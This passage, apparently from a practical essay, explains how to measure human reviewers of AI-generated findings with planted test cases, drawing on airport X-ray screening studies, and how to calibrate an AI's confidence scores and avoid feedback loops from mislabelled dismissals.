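Both calculations assume that reviewers' verdicts are right. If reviewers recognise only 65% of the real problems among the discards, finding none in a sample of 300 discards is consistent with about 460 missed problems overall instead of 300. Reviewers may do worse if they know they are reading discards, because they will expect to find nothing. Mixing the discards with ordinary findings, without labels, would reduce this effect.

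### Planted test cases

A team can measure how often reviewers overlook real problems by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when something looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the object was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again without it.

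Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to plant an object in 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of those items. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's performance on the planted images, the odds of success on the covert tests rose by nearly half.

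However, screeners caught planted images more often than real items, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images may find fewer than 90% of real weapons. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found visible artifacts or implausible scenes in 34% of planted images. The rate was 8% for objects placed in a bag and 65% for objects placed among loose items in a tray. Scores at the airport also rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners came to recognise the images.

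The same difficulties apply to AI findings. A planted contradiction may be neater than a real one, and reviewers may learn to recognise the ones their manager writes. The test cases need replacing regularly, preferably with disguised copies of real problems that someone once missed. They should also stay within the organisation that runs the search, because sending invented flaws to volunteer maintainers would waste the time that the test is meant to protect.

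A company can plant known violations in its transcripts before the search begins and track them through every stage. Suppose it plants 100. The search flags 90, the verifier keeps 85, and reviewers confirm 68. Reviewers miss 17, more than the 15 missed by the search and the verifier combined, so improving the review would take priority over improving the AI.

Measuring individual reviewers takes a long time. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker screeners, if the images were hard enough. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for extra training, need about 200 or more. A reviewer who reads 80 findings a week, 3% of them planted, would take 42 weeks to reach 100 planted findings. A team that reads 500 a week would reach 100 in seven weeks, so a company can measure its reviewers as a group much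 sooner than it can compare individuals.

### Learning from reviewers' verdicts

Reviewers' verdicts can also improve the probabilities in the display rule. For example, the AI could state its confidence in each finding, and reviewers could judge 200 randomly chosen findings at each confidence level.

| AI's stated confidence | Findings judged | Real | Probability to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
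| 70–89% | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 50–69% | 200 | 10 | 5% |

The AI is far too confident, but its confidence still separates better findings from worse ones. A team can keep similar records for each type of problem. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu recommends teaching a triage model the product's known false alarms, its rules for duplicates and the usual severity of different problems, while leaving the final decision to people.

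If reviewers have rejected all ten findings of some type, the share that are real could still be as high as 26%. Setting the probability to zero would hide later findings of that type from reviewers on very little evidence.

Wrong dismissals are a bigger danger. Suppose 10% of reported permission flaws are real, finding a real one is worth $500, and a review costs $25. A review is worthwhile if the finding has at least a 5% chance of being real, so these findings should be reviewed. But if tired reviewers wrongly dismiss 60% of the real flaws, only 4% of the reports will be recorded as real. The system then stops showing permission flaws to reviewers, so no new verdicts arrive to correct the 4% estimate. The measured precision of the remaining findings may rise, which would make the change look like an improvement.

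A second reviewer or a working reproducer has to check some of the dismissals independently. Continuing to show reviewers a few random findings of each silenced type won't help if the same people keep making the same mistake, because they would again confirm about 4%.

The reason for each dismissal also matters. Curl's maintainers classed most of OSS-Scanner's findings as real bugs but not security flaws. If the project had recorded those verdicts simply as "rejected", a system trained on them would become less confident that such bugs are real, even though its mistake was calling them vulnerabilities. Reports that a team closes for lack of time need their own label. If they count as false alarms, the system will learn to report less, whether or not its findings are true.
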